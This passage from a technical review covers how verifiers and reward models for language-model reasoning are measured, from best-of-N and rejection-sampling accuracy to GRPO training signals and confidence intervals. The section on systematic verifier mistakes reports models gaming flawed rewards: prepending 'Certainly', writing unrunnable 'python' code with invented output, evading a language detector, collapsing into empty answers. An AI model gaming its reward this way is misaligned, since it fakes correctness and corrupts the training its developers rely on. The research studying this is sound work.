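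Across the 11 PRMs in their final comparison, best-of-8 accuracy and balanced F1 on ProcessBench have a correlation of 0.84. Without the team's two final PRMs, which lead on both measures, the correlation falls to about 0.33. The outcome verifier Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B had the second-best best-of-8 accuracy of all 12 reward models, at 68.9%, but a balanced F1 of only 38.9%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had a slightly lower best-of-8 accuracy, 67.6%, despite a balanced F1 of 73.5%.

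Grading by final answers also makes the chosen solutions look better than they are. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check the reasoning behind right final answers. Choosing from more samples did not reduce the share of these answers that had flawed reasoning. The problem affected pass@N more than the other measures, so the score for perfect selection also overstates how good the solutions are.

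Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *SAPO* that best-of-N accuracy can fall while step-labelling accuracy rises. They trained small models together with their verifiers over several rounds. With at least 50 solutions per question from a half-billion-parameter model, every verifier's best-of-N accuracy fell after several rounds, while the PRMs became steadily better at labelling steps. They conclude that best-of-N is unreliable for grading PRMs, and offer two step-level test sets instead, with 3,786 mathematics examples and 1,499 programming examples. But they excluded solutions with right final answers and wrong steps, which are the cases central to the objection to best-of-N.

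The fall in best-of-N accuracy may also have been real, with the verifiers becoming worse at choosing answers as they became better at judging steps. If only the final answer matters, best-of-N accuracy directly measures how well a verifier does its job, provided that the test uses the same answer-writing model, the same kind of problem and the same N. It is a poor measure of how well a PRM judges the reasoning, which matters more when people will read the solution or when the PRM will reward individual steps. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of measure.

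### Equal pairwise accuracy, unequal choices

Best-of-N tests take a lot of compute because the verifier has to score many answers to every problem, so a predictor that takes less would be useful. Pairwise accuracy is one candidate. Scores on RewardBench 2, which uses a closely related measure, had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. However, pairwise accuracy averages over the whole ranking, while best-of-N depends only on which answer the verifier ranks first.

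Suppose a model has written eight right and eight wrong answers to a problem. Verifier A ranks the right answers above the wrong ones, except that each wrong answer has a 10% chance of outranking every right one. With verifier B, each right answer instead has a 10% chance of ranking below every wrong one. Both have an expected pairwise accuracy of 0.90.

Verifier A picks a right answer only if none of the eight wrong answers jumps to the top, which happens with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Verifier B picks a wrong answer only if all eight right answers fall to the bottom, which happens with probability 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million.

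AUROC and balanced accuracy don't separate the two verifiers either. AUROC is also 0.90 for both, and balanced accuracy at the best threshold is 0.95 for both. At that threshold, A accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones, while B accepts 90% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. A low score for a right answer does little harm if another right answer scores well, but a single wrong answer with a very high score can end up being chosen.

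### Sampling until the verifier accepts

A system can also draw answers one at a time and return the first that the verifier accepts. This is rejection sampling. Given enough tries, the returned answer is right as often as accepted answers are right in general, so its accuracy equals the verifier's precision:

precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of the model's answers that are right. The table compares two verifiers for a model with p = 0.20.

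| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Right answers among those accepted | 69% | 88% |
| Average number of samples until one is accepted | 3.8 | 7.4 |

The strict verifier has much lower balanced accuracy, but the system returns better answers when using it. The verifier rejects 40% of correct answers, but the system can replace each of these with another sample. It can't replace a wrong answer after returning it.

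The verifier with the higher ratio of TPR to FPR has the higher precision, whatever the model's accuracy, as long as each verifier's rates stay the same. Before verification, the odds that an answer is right are 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. Acceptance multiplies these odds by TPR/FPR, which is 9 for the lenient verifier and 30 for the strict one.

Precision also limits the accuracy that more sampling can reach. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit for programs from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short coding tasks. They used the original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were actually correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several weaker models, the limit was below GPT-4o's single-try accuracy, so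 they could not match it however many programs they wrote.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of tries was often below 10, and in some cases it was zero. Problems that need many tries are usually hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong.

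Iyengar reports that on HumanEval, the original tests accepted only 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o. This result and the previous finding can both be true because they use different denominators. If the tests accept every correct program, a weak model that is right 10% of the time, with an FPR of 1.5%, has a precision of 88%. A strong model that is right 85% of the time, with an FPR of 31%, has a precision of 95%. The strong model has higher precision because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass.

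A verifier's error rates therefore need to be measured again whenever the answer-writing model changes. Iyengar found the same effect in reward models with a fixed threshold. Of 19 reward models, 16 passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter version. Only 9 did so when he set a separate threshold for each answer-writing model so that 90% of its right answers passed. Pass-or-fail tests can't be adjusted this way because they have no threshold.

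### The start of the ROC curve

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) proves that, for a single problem, the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N depends only on the verifier's ROC curve and the model's own accuracy, p. Rejection sampling uses one point on the curve, while best-of-N uses the whole curve.

With two samples, the full curve isn't needed, because AUROC is enough:

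best-of-2 accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC

The first term covers the case where both answers are right. The second covers the case where one is right and one is wrong, so the verifier must rank a single pair. With more samples, the curve's shape matters too. The table shows verifiers A and B with a model that is right half the time, so the number of right answers varies from one set of samples to the next.

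| Samples | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 77% | 91% |
| 16 | 44% | Over 99.9% |
| 64 | 4% | Over 99.9% |

As the number of samples grows, what matters is the start of the curve, near the bottom-left corner. If the curve leaves the corner with slope m, the accuracy of both methods approaches:

m × p / (m × p + 1 − p)

This is the precision formula again, with the slope m in place of TPR/FPR. For a model that is right 20% of the time, a slope of 9 gives an accuracy of 69% and a slope of 30 gives 88%. Verifier A's highest-scoring answers are all wrong, so its curve starts flat and its accuracy approaches 0%. Verifier B's highest-scoring answers are all correct, so its curve starts vertical and its accuracy approaches 100%.

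Dorner and colleagues also proved that results with few samples can't establish what will happen with many. They tested this on GSM8K with answers from Qwen3-1.7B. On one question, different verifiers had almost the same best-of-N accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. Across the whole test set, the verifiers Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B started with the same accuracy but differed clearly as the number of samples grew.

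The team collected 1,000 scored answers per question and used each question's ROC curve to predict the accuracy of both methods. The predictions were close, and on one question the errors stayed below one percentage point. The same answers were used for both the curves and the simulated results, so the experiment checks the formulas but doesn't show that a curve from a small sample would predict accuracy as well.

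Small samples are a particular problem here because the start of the curve depends on rare mistakes. If a verifier accepts none of 100 labelled wrong answers, its FPR could still be nearly 3%. With a TPR of 0.60 and a model that is right 20% of the time, precision is 83% at an FPR of 3% and 99% at an FPR of 0.1%. A test needs a few hundred wrong answers to reliably distinguish verifiers with these two FPRs.

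The theory also shows that best-of-N accuracy can't fall as N grows if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. Verifier A's curve isn't concave, and its accuracy peaks at four samples. When the curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, although it is harder to run in parallel.

Pairwise accuracy is a better guide if the developer can choose N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) studied how often the chosen response beats a fresh response from the same model. By this standard, it proved that best-of-N is close to optimal if the verifier makes few mistakes on pairs of the model's own responses and N is well chosen. If N is too large, the verifier can still select poor responses with high scores. A developer using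 verifier A would need more than pairwise accuracy to find out that four samples are better than 16.

### Predicting success with a limited budget

Most systems can afford only a limited number of samples. Iyengar gives a formula for this case. The verifier accepts or rejects each of N answers, and the system returns a random accepted answer or fails if there are none. If s is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, then for a single problem:

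probability of success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues describe, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. For the verifiers above, s is 0.26 for the lenient one and 0.136 for the strict one. With three samples, the lenient verifier succeeds 41% of the time and the strict one 31%. They are level at about nine samples, and with 32 the strict verifier succeeds 87% of the time and the lenient one 69%. We therefore can't tell which verifier is better from a measure that ignores N.

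On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs for agents to fix, accepting only fixes that a verifier scored at least 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent made one attempt per bug. The verifier rejected some correct fixes, and there were no others to choose from. With four or more attempts, a strict threshold worked better.

Iyengar gives a second formula for systems that return the highest-scoring answer. As N grows, the success rate approaches the precision among answers with the very highest scores, which can differ greatly between tasks. On MATH-500, the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues used, choosing by a combined score from several judges and reward models gave the right answer 86–93% of the time, against about 81% when critics accepted or rejected each answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, choosing by the combined score gave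 the right answer only about 43% of the time, less often than using a single critic's verdict (46–49%).

Asking more critics doesn't always help, because they often make the same mistakes. At least six of eight critics accepted the same wrong answer in a third of 11,015 cases on MATH-500. When Iyengar took the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one, the share of right answers accepted (TPR) rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the share of wrong answers accepted (FPR) from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio of TPR to FPR fell slightly, and the success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, the extra verdicts cut the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

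Iyengar's method needs a small set of problems with labelled answers, and it predicts best when it keeps each problem's results separate. Using error rates pooled over all GPQA problems, it predicted that nine verdicts would add 10.0 points with 64 samples. Using each problem's own results, it predicted 4.6 points, close to the actual 4.8. The critics' TPR and FPR both varied with a problem's difficulty, which the pooled rates did not reflect.

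The method is more reliable for choosing a setup than for predicting exact success rates. On unseen problems, its best version for each setting came within 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. But when the system returned the highest-scoring fix on SWE-bench Verified, a simple curve fitted to early results predicted the success rate with an average error of 1.6 points, compared with 3.3 for the method.

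### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a simpler measure to compare 37 open models on nine benchmarks. They call the model that writes the answers the solver and define:

verifier gain = precision − solver's accuracy

For the solver that is right 20% of the time, the lenient verifier has a gain of 49 points and the strict one has a gain of 68. Gain depends on the solver as well as the verifier, since a solver that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points.

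The team tested verifier gain with 12 models, pairing each as solver with each as verifier. The solver kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer, up to a fixed limit. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better with a limit of ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the measure assumes unlimited attempts.

Verifier gain can overstate the improvement from resampling, though, because it uses precision over a whole dataset and so shares pooled AUROC's weakness. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard problem, a verifier that accepts every answer to the easy problem and none to the hard one has a precision of 90%. The solver's accuracy is 50%, so the gain is 40 points even though resampling improves nothing. Averaging precision over problems, and counting a problem as a failure if the verifier accepts none of its answers, would avoid this error.

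Lu and colleagues found that a verifier's accuracy poorly predicted how much it improved results. Models that were better at solving problems judged answers more accurately, but they gained no more than weaker models from checking their own work. They were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. Gains were largest when the verifier and the model being checked came from different families, and they shrank as the two models' solutions became more similar.

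Training for reasoning strengthened this pattern. It raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy as solvers by 35.4 points on average but also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Their gains from checking their own answers were small, possibly because they already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

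Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic puzzles than in tests of factual knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than solving the puzzle, but checking a factual answer usually takes the same knowledge as giving it.

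## Which measures predict how well a verifier trains a model?

Reinforcement learning often turns verdicts into a training signal by comparing answers to the same prompt. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model writes several answers and the verifier gives each one a reward, such as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect". The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage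 is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### From error rates to a training signal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how a verifier's mistakes change this signal. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability x, the average reward q is the measured pass rate from earlier, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

q = FPR + J × x

σ = √(q × (1 − q))

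In a large group, a correct answer has an expected advantage of (TPR − q)/σ and an incorrect one (FPR − q)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first removes q:

advantage gap = (TPR − FPR)/σ = J/σ

If J is above 0, training favours correct answers on average. If J is 0, it favours neither, and if J is below 0, it favours wrong ones. In the team's simplified model of training, the share of wrong answers falls at a rate proportional to (J/σ) × x² × (1 − x)². Learning is therefore slow on prompts the model almost always gets right or wrong, and it can't start on prompts the model never gets right. The theory predicts that as long as J is positive, the verifier's mistakes slow training but don't change its final result.

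By this measure, the best verifier for training can differ from the best one for choosing answers. In the earlier example of sampling until the verifier accepts, a strict verifier (TPR 0.60, FPR 0.02) returned better answers than a lenient one (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.10). But the lenient verifier has the higher J, 0.80 against 0.58. When the model is right 20% of the time, J/σ is 1.82 for the lenient verifier and 1.69 for the strict one. When the model is right 80% of the time, J/σ is still 1.82 for the lenient verifier but falls to 1.16 for the strict one.

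### Experiments with random mistakes

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used unit tests to get the true verdicts, then flipped these at random at chosen rates. They trained the model five times at each setting, for 1,410 steps per run, with eight answers per prompt. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 held-out problems on its first try.

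| J | TPR | FPR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16% |

The results match the predicted direction in every row. They don't show that noisy training would eventually reach 20.8%, because the runs stopped while the settings were still far apart. In the team's own analysis, mistakes do change the final accuracy when developers add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, as many developers do, because the point where training settles then depends on J. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors in training, cites one experiment with such a penalty and a fixed training length, in which random mistakes lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending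 heavily on the model.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that J doesn't fully determine the speed of learning. The verifier that made only false positives produced a weaker model than the one that made only false negatives, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are often more damaging. They connect this result to their formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas predict faster progress when there are no false negatives, which is the opposite of the result.

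σ at the start of training explains the result better. When the model is right 12.8% of the time, the verifier with only false negatives accepts about 4% of all answers, and the one with only false positives accepts about 74%. J/σ is then 1.56 for the first and 0.68 for the second. In groups of eight, the false-negative verifier's lead shrinks to about 25%, because it often rejects the whole group and leaves the model nothing to learn from. This calculation is rough because it treats all problems as equally hard, but it suggests that random false positives do most harm on problems the model usually gets wrong. On problems the model usually gets right, the same formula favours the verifier with only false positives.

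### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

Random flips poorly imitate most real verifiers, which tend to make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain property. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such errors systematic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. A model can learn to trigger or avoid these errors, so the verifier's error rates can change during training.

The team trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training with a perfect verifier raised the share of correct answers from about 20% to about 90%. They then introduced different errors into the verifier.

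| Planted mistake | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Plateau at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to almost no correct answers |

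Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for models rewarded for "Certainly" and 0.6% for models rewarded for "python", compared with 85.6% for models trained with a perfect verifier. The two keywords differed because models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution, while models rewarded for "python" wrote code they could not run and made up its output.

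Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage to predict such outcomes. It is the average advantage of the answers that contain the trigger, computed using the true verdicts. A negative value means that these answers are worse than the rest. The team repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while those with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value faded and did little harm.

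The "python" result is a counterexample to the rule that only a negative J leads to collapse. This verifier accepts every correct answer, so its TPR is 1 and its J, which is 1 − FPR, cannot be negative. The rule fails here because it relies on all wrong answers being equally likely to be accepted. This verifier accepted only the wrong answers that contained the keyword, so training reinforced a habit that produces wrong answers.

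A verifier with lower error rates before training can also train a worse model. One verifier with planted errors accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right number on either side, while another accepted them on one side only. The one-sided verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, so it had higher accuracy and a higher J, but it trained worse models, especially with OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

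The verifier that rejected answers in English shows the opposite problem. Its J was close to 0 at first because it rejected nearly every correct answer. The Qwen model then switched to Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to evade the language detector by adding repetitive English words. After that, both models improved at arithmetic.

These were simple errors planted in a single arithmetic task, whereas real verifiers probably have several overlapping weaknesses. The experiments prove that a low error rate doesn't guarantee good training, but they don't show how often realistic verifiers cause a collapse.

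### A real test suite with gaps

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found a milder result with a widely used test suite. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 tasks from MBPP, with either of two test suites as the verifier. The original suite has about three tests per task and accepts some wrong programs. The other has about 105 generated tests per task. All other settings were the same, and Zhang registered the main analysis before collecting the data.

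After 400 steps, the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out problems than the model trained on the larger suite, averaged over five runs each. The upper confidence limit for this loss was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. However, training had raised held-out scores by less than three points. A loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of that gain, so the result doesn't rule out a meaningful loss. The original tests also overstated progress, since the average reward during training was 8.37 points higher than with the larger suite.

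These mistakes are systematic too, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. But the model didn't learn to write more such programs. About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the larger suite, and this share stayed flat throughout training. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth either, although a modest rise in one of them could have gone undetected. Zhang found that untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and a search turned up no signs of deliberate cheating. These tests had no equivalent of the keyword "python", a single trick that worked across tasks.

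The averages also don't show which tasks the mistakes occur on. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model and ran both suites on them. On tasks where this check found a gap, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The check's results had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the later distribution of false rewards across tasks. Repairing the tests for only 18 tasks would remove about half of the false rewards.

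Each task matters separately because GRPO compares answers only within a group. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger suite, so the training signal favoured only those programs. The suite's overall J was well above 0 and didn't reveal this. However, the larger suite is also imperfect. Zhang checked all the first model's accepted programs that failed the larger suite and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or invalid test inputs.

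### What average error rates leave out

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow training, while false positives that the model can reproduce make it plateau or collapse. Systematic errors that the model can't exploit usually cause a gradual loss or very little harm. This explains how Egashira and colleagues could see a collapse while Zhang saw almost no effect, although both studied systematic false positives.

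A verifier's average error rate on a fixed test set can't show whether the model will find a verifier mistake it can exploit. In one study in the review, a model trained against a yes-or-no critic collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers that the critic accepted. All ten runs used the same critic, so no measure of the critic taken before training could have distinguished the failed runs from the others.

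The rate also depends on whose answers the verifier judges. The review cites a verifier working without reference answers whose TNR fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models writing the answers got stronger. The review found no direct measurement of such a change during training for reference-based verifiers, so it treats the change as a hypothesis for them. It recommends measuring FPR and FNR (the false negative rate, 1 − TPR) on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of training. This would expose a keyword trick once the model had learned it, but only if there is also a trustworthy way to check the answers.

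How well a verifier trains a model also depends on the model. With 40% of verdicts flipped (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though its J was higher, at 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards (J = 0) and 29.1 from true ones. Some researchers think the model had already seen the test problems, and others think the training algorithm amplified habits it already had. Either way, a gain on this benchmark is weak evidence that a verifier is good. This affects much of the field, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

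Accuracy on a fixed test still partly predicts how well a verifier trains a model. In one study, critics that were at most 81% accurate left the trained model worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Smaller differences in accuracy are much less predictive. The trained verifier xVerify judges answers far more accurately than the rule-based checker math-verify, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

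The review also notes that some researchers recommend prioritising precision and others J. The theory supports J when mistakes are random. When the model can trigger false positives, neither measure is reliable, because both are initially averaged over answers that the model will soon stop writing. Developers then need to search for answers that fool the verifier, such as empty responses or stock phrases, and test how often these pass.

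### Equal at selection, unequal in training

Verifiers with similar best-of-N results can differ in how well they train a model. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers for agents that fix software bugs. Each verifier reads the full record of an attempt and gives a probability that it fixed the bug. When used to choose among attempts, verifier A improved the success rate by 4.7% and verifier B by 4.5%. When the scores were used as rewards, the model trained with A improved steadily, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

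The verifiers differed on two other measures. A's AUROC was higher by 0.095, and its expected calibration error was about a third of B's. Shum and colleagues argue that both differences matter in training. Selection uses only the highest score, whereas training uses every score, so a verifier that often ranks failed attempts above successful ones causes many updates in the wrong direction. This is a good reason to care about AUROC, but the team calculated it over attempts at all bugs together, and training that compares attempts at the same bug depends on the ranking within each bug.

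Their argument for calibration is weaker. They reason that calibrated scores produce the same average update as the true labels. But the constant verifier described earlier is perfectly calibrated, and a model trained with it would learn nothing because every answer gets the same reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also cancels some calibration errors, since adding a constant to all scores or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. Calibration matters more when developers add the score to another reward, because the score's scale then affects how much it contributes to the total.

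Shum and colleagues added the score from their final verifier, SWE-RM, to a reward based on unit tests. The agent trained with this reward fixed 54.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained with the tests alone. The score can separate two attempts that both pass or both fail, which the tests can't do.

Comparing verifiers A and B can't establish whether AUROC, calibration or something else caused the collapse. Both were trained on 20,000 attempts, but A's data had two successes per failure and came from several models and bug collections, while B's had four failures per success and came from one outside model and one collection. An agent trained with a third verifier, which the team calls poorly calibrated, fixed 12.0% of the bugs in another benchmark, SWE-bench Live, compared with 20.4% when SWE-RM's scores were the only reward. But this verifier also had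 a lower AUROC, and its training set was about a twentieth the size of SWE-RM's. A cleaner test would be to correct B's scores with a rising calibration curve, which keeps their order and therefore their AUROC, and then repeat the training.

### How far a reward model's accuracy predicts the result

The usual measure for reward models is pairwise accuracy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well it predicts the quality of the trained model, or policy. They built ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained on preference data with a different share of labels flipped. They treated each one in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how often the substitute agreed with the standard on RewardBench pairs, trained one policy on each, and used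 the standard's scores to compare how much the two policies improved.

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with PPO results and 0.75 with best-of-N results. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, which seems harsh for these figures, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent data points. The link was much weaker in some areas, such as mathematics, where accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results but only 0.15 with PPO results.

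Comparing a top-ranked response with a middling one gave the best predictions for PPO, while comparing a middling response with a poor one gave the best predictions for best-of-N. The team attributes this difference to PPO changing the model more, so that the reward model increasingly has to judge very good responses. Testing more responses per prompt also improved the predictions, even with the same labelling budget.

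Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predict training results better than its average score does. This fits the evidence from verifiers, where the model being trained can exploit a weakness that doesn't show in the verifier's average score.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a more accurate reward model may not train a better policy. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, and one reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 while another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both models have the same accuracy because they rank the answers in the same order, but the variance of the first model's scores is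 1,600 times larger.

The team calls this quantity reward variance and measures it on answers that the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount is at least proportional to:

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

In the example, the lower bound on training time is about 12 times longer for the second reward model. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient, which determines how training changes the policy, becomes very small when reward variance is low. A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly, so the proof also shows that its rate of change is small. The policy's parameters therefore move slowly, and so does its average reward under both the reward model and the true standard.

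A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly, because it can rank all possible answers correctly but give almost identical scores to the ones the policy actually generates. Rescaling the scores doesn't fix this if they differ widely only on answers the policy almost never generates. Razin and colleagues also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can train a policy quickly if it gives one good answer a much higher score than everything else. These are extreme cases that show what is possible, and the proofs of fast learning use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer.

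Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, and treated ArmoRM, the former RewardBench leader, as the true standard. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. A sixth ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. Despite its perfect accuracy, it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did.

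After one pass through the data, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is no reason to think that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six reward models and one was designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. In the first few passes, an imperfect reward model improved the policy faster than ArmoRM did. With longer training, gains from imperfect models level off sooner and can reverse as the policy exploits their mistakes. Variance therefore matters most for how fast the policy improves early on, while accuracy matters most for how long training can safely continue.

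Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing a reward model on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues, however, found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own trained the policy poorly. The difference may come from how each team built its reward models. Randomly flipped labels probably reduce accuracy on all kinds of responses, whereas training on different models' responses can make a reward model accurate on only some of them. Published reward models also differ in their training data, so testing on the policy's own responses is the safer choice.

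Which reward model trains best also depends on the policy, because a reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's typical answers but nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and no single one was best for every policy. The lowest-scoring, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained with it made the largest gains on its own scores, but not the largest true gains, because it was inaccurate. Low variance might also explain why the best reward models on RewardBench 2 trained a policy from a different lineage so poorly, but that would need a direct test.

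Reward variance doesn't matter in best-of-N, where only the order of the scores counts and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Its importance in training may also depend on the algorithm. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which should offset some of the effect of closely spaced scores. The proof doesn't cover that step, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold in experiments with GRPO.

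## What does a single headline score hide?

Whichever measure researchers choose, the score also depends on which items they tested, how many of the labels were wrong, how they averaged the results and how they ran the verifier. Each of these can change a score by more than the gap between leading verifiers.

### Sampling error

Suppose a verifier rejects 80 of 100 incorrect solutions. Its measured TNR is 80%, but another 100 solutions of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test items as a random sample from a larger pool. For a share p measured on n independent items:

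standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

In the example, the standard error is 4 points, so the interval is about ±8 points, from 72% to 88%. Halving its width takes four times as many items.

Balanced F1 inherits the errors of both its parts. If a and b are the accuracies on faulty and correct solutions, then approximately:

standard error of F1 = 2 × √(b⁴ × SE(a)² + a⁴ × SE(b)²) / (a + b)²

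If the verifier also accepts 95 of 100 correct solutions, its balanced F1 is 86.9%, ±5 points. The lower accuracy has the larger effect on F1, so when the two accuracies are far apart, F1 can be less certain than either of them. For example, if the verifier caught only 20% of the errors, an uncertainty of ±8 points in that figure would become about ±11 points in F1.

On Hard2Verify, which has only 42 correct solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's localisation score of 52.5% has an interval of about ±8.5 points. ProcessBench is much larger, so a verifier that was right on 80% of correct solutions and 80% of incorrect ones in every subset would have an average F1 of 80% ± 1.5 points. Even so, the 0.9-point gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.5 in the 2026 results could easily be due to chance.

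These formulas assume independent items, but steps from one solution, or several solutions to one problem, tend to be right or wrong together. If a verifier always got all nine of a prompt's RM-Bench comparisons right or all nine wrong, the 11,943 comparisons would contain only as much information as 1,327 independent ones, and the true interval would be three times as wide as the formula gives. A clustered standard error corrects for this by accounting for how closely results agree within each group. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small.

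Critics that sample their answers add more noise. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such statistics, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging scores over several runs reduces this noise. A majority vote over the runs measures a different and often better verifier, so it is not a substitute for averaging.

### Comparing verifiers item by item

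When two verifiers judge the same items, comparing their separate confidence intervals wastes information. Suppose verifier A is right on 80 of 100 faulty solutions and verifier B on 72. If we treat their results as separate samples, the 8-point gap has a confidence interval of about ±12 points, so it could be chance. Much of that uncertainty comes from how hard the 100 solutions happened to be to judge, which affects both verifiers.

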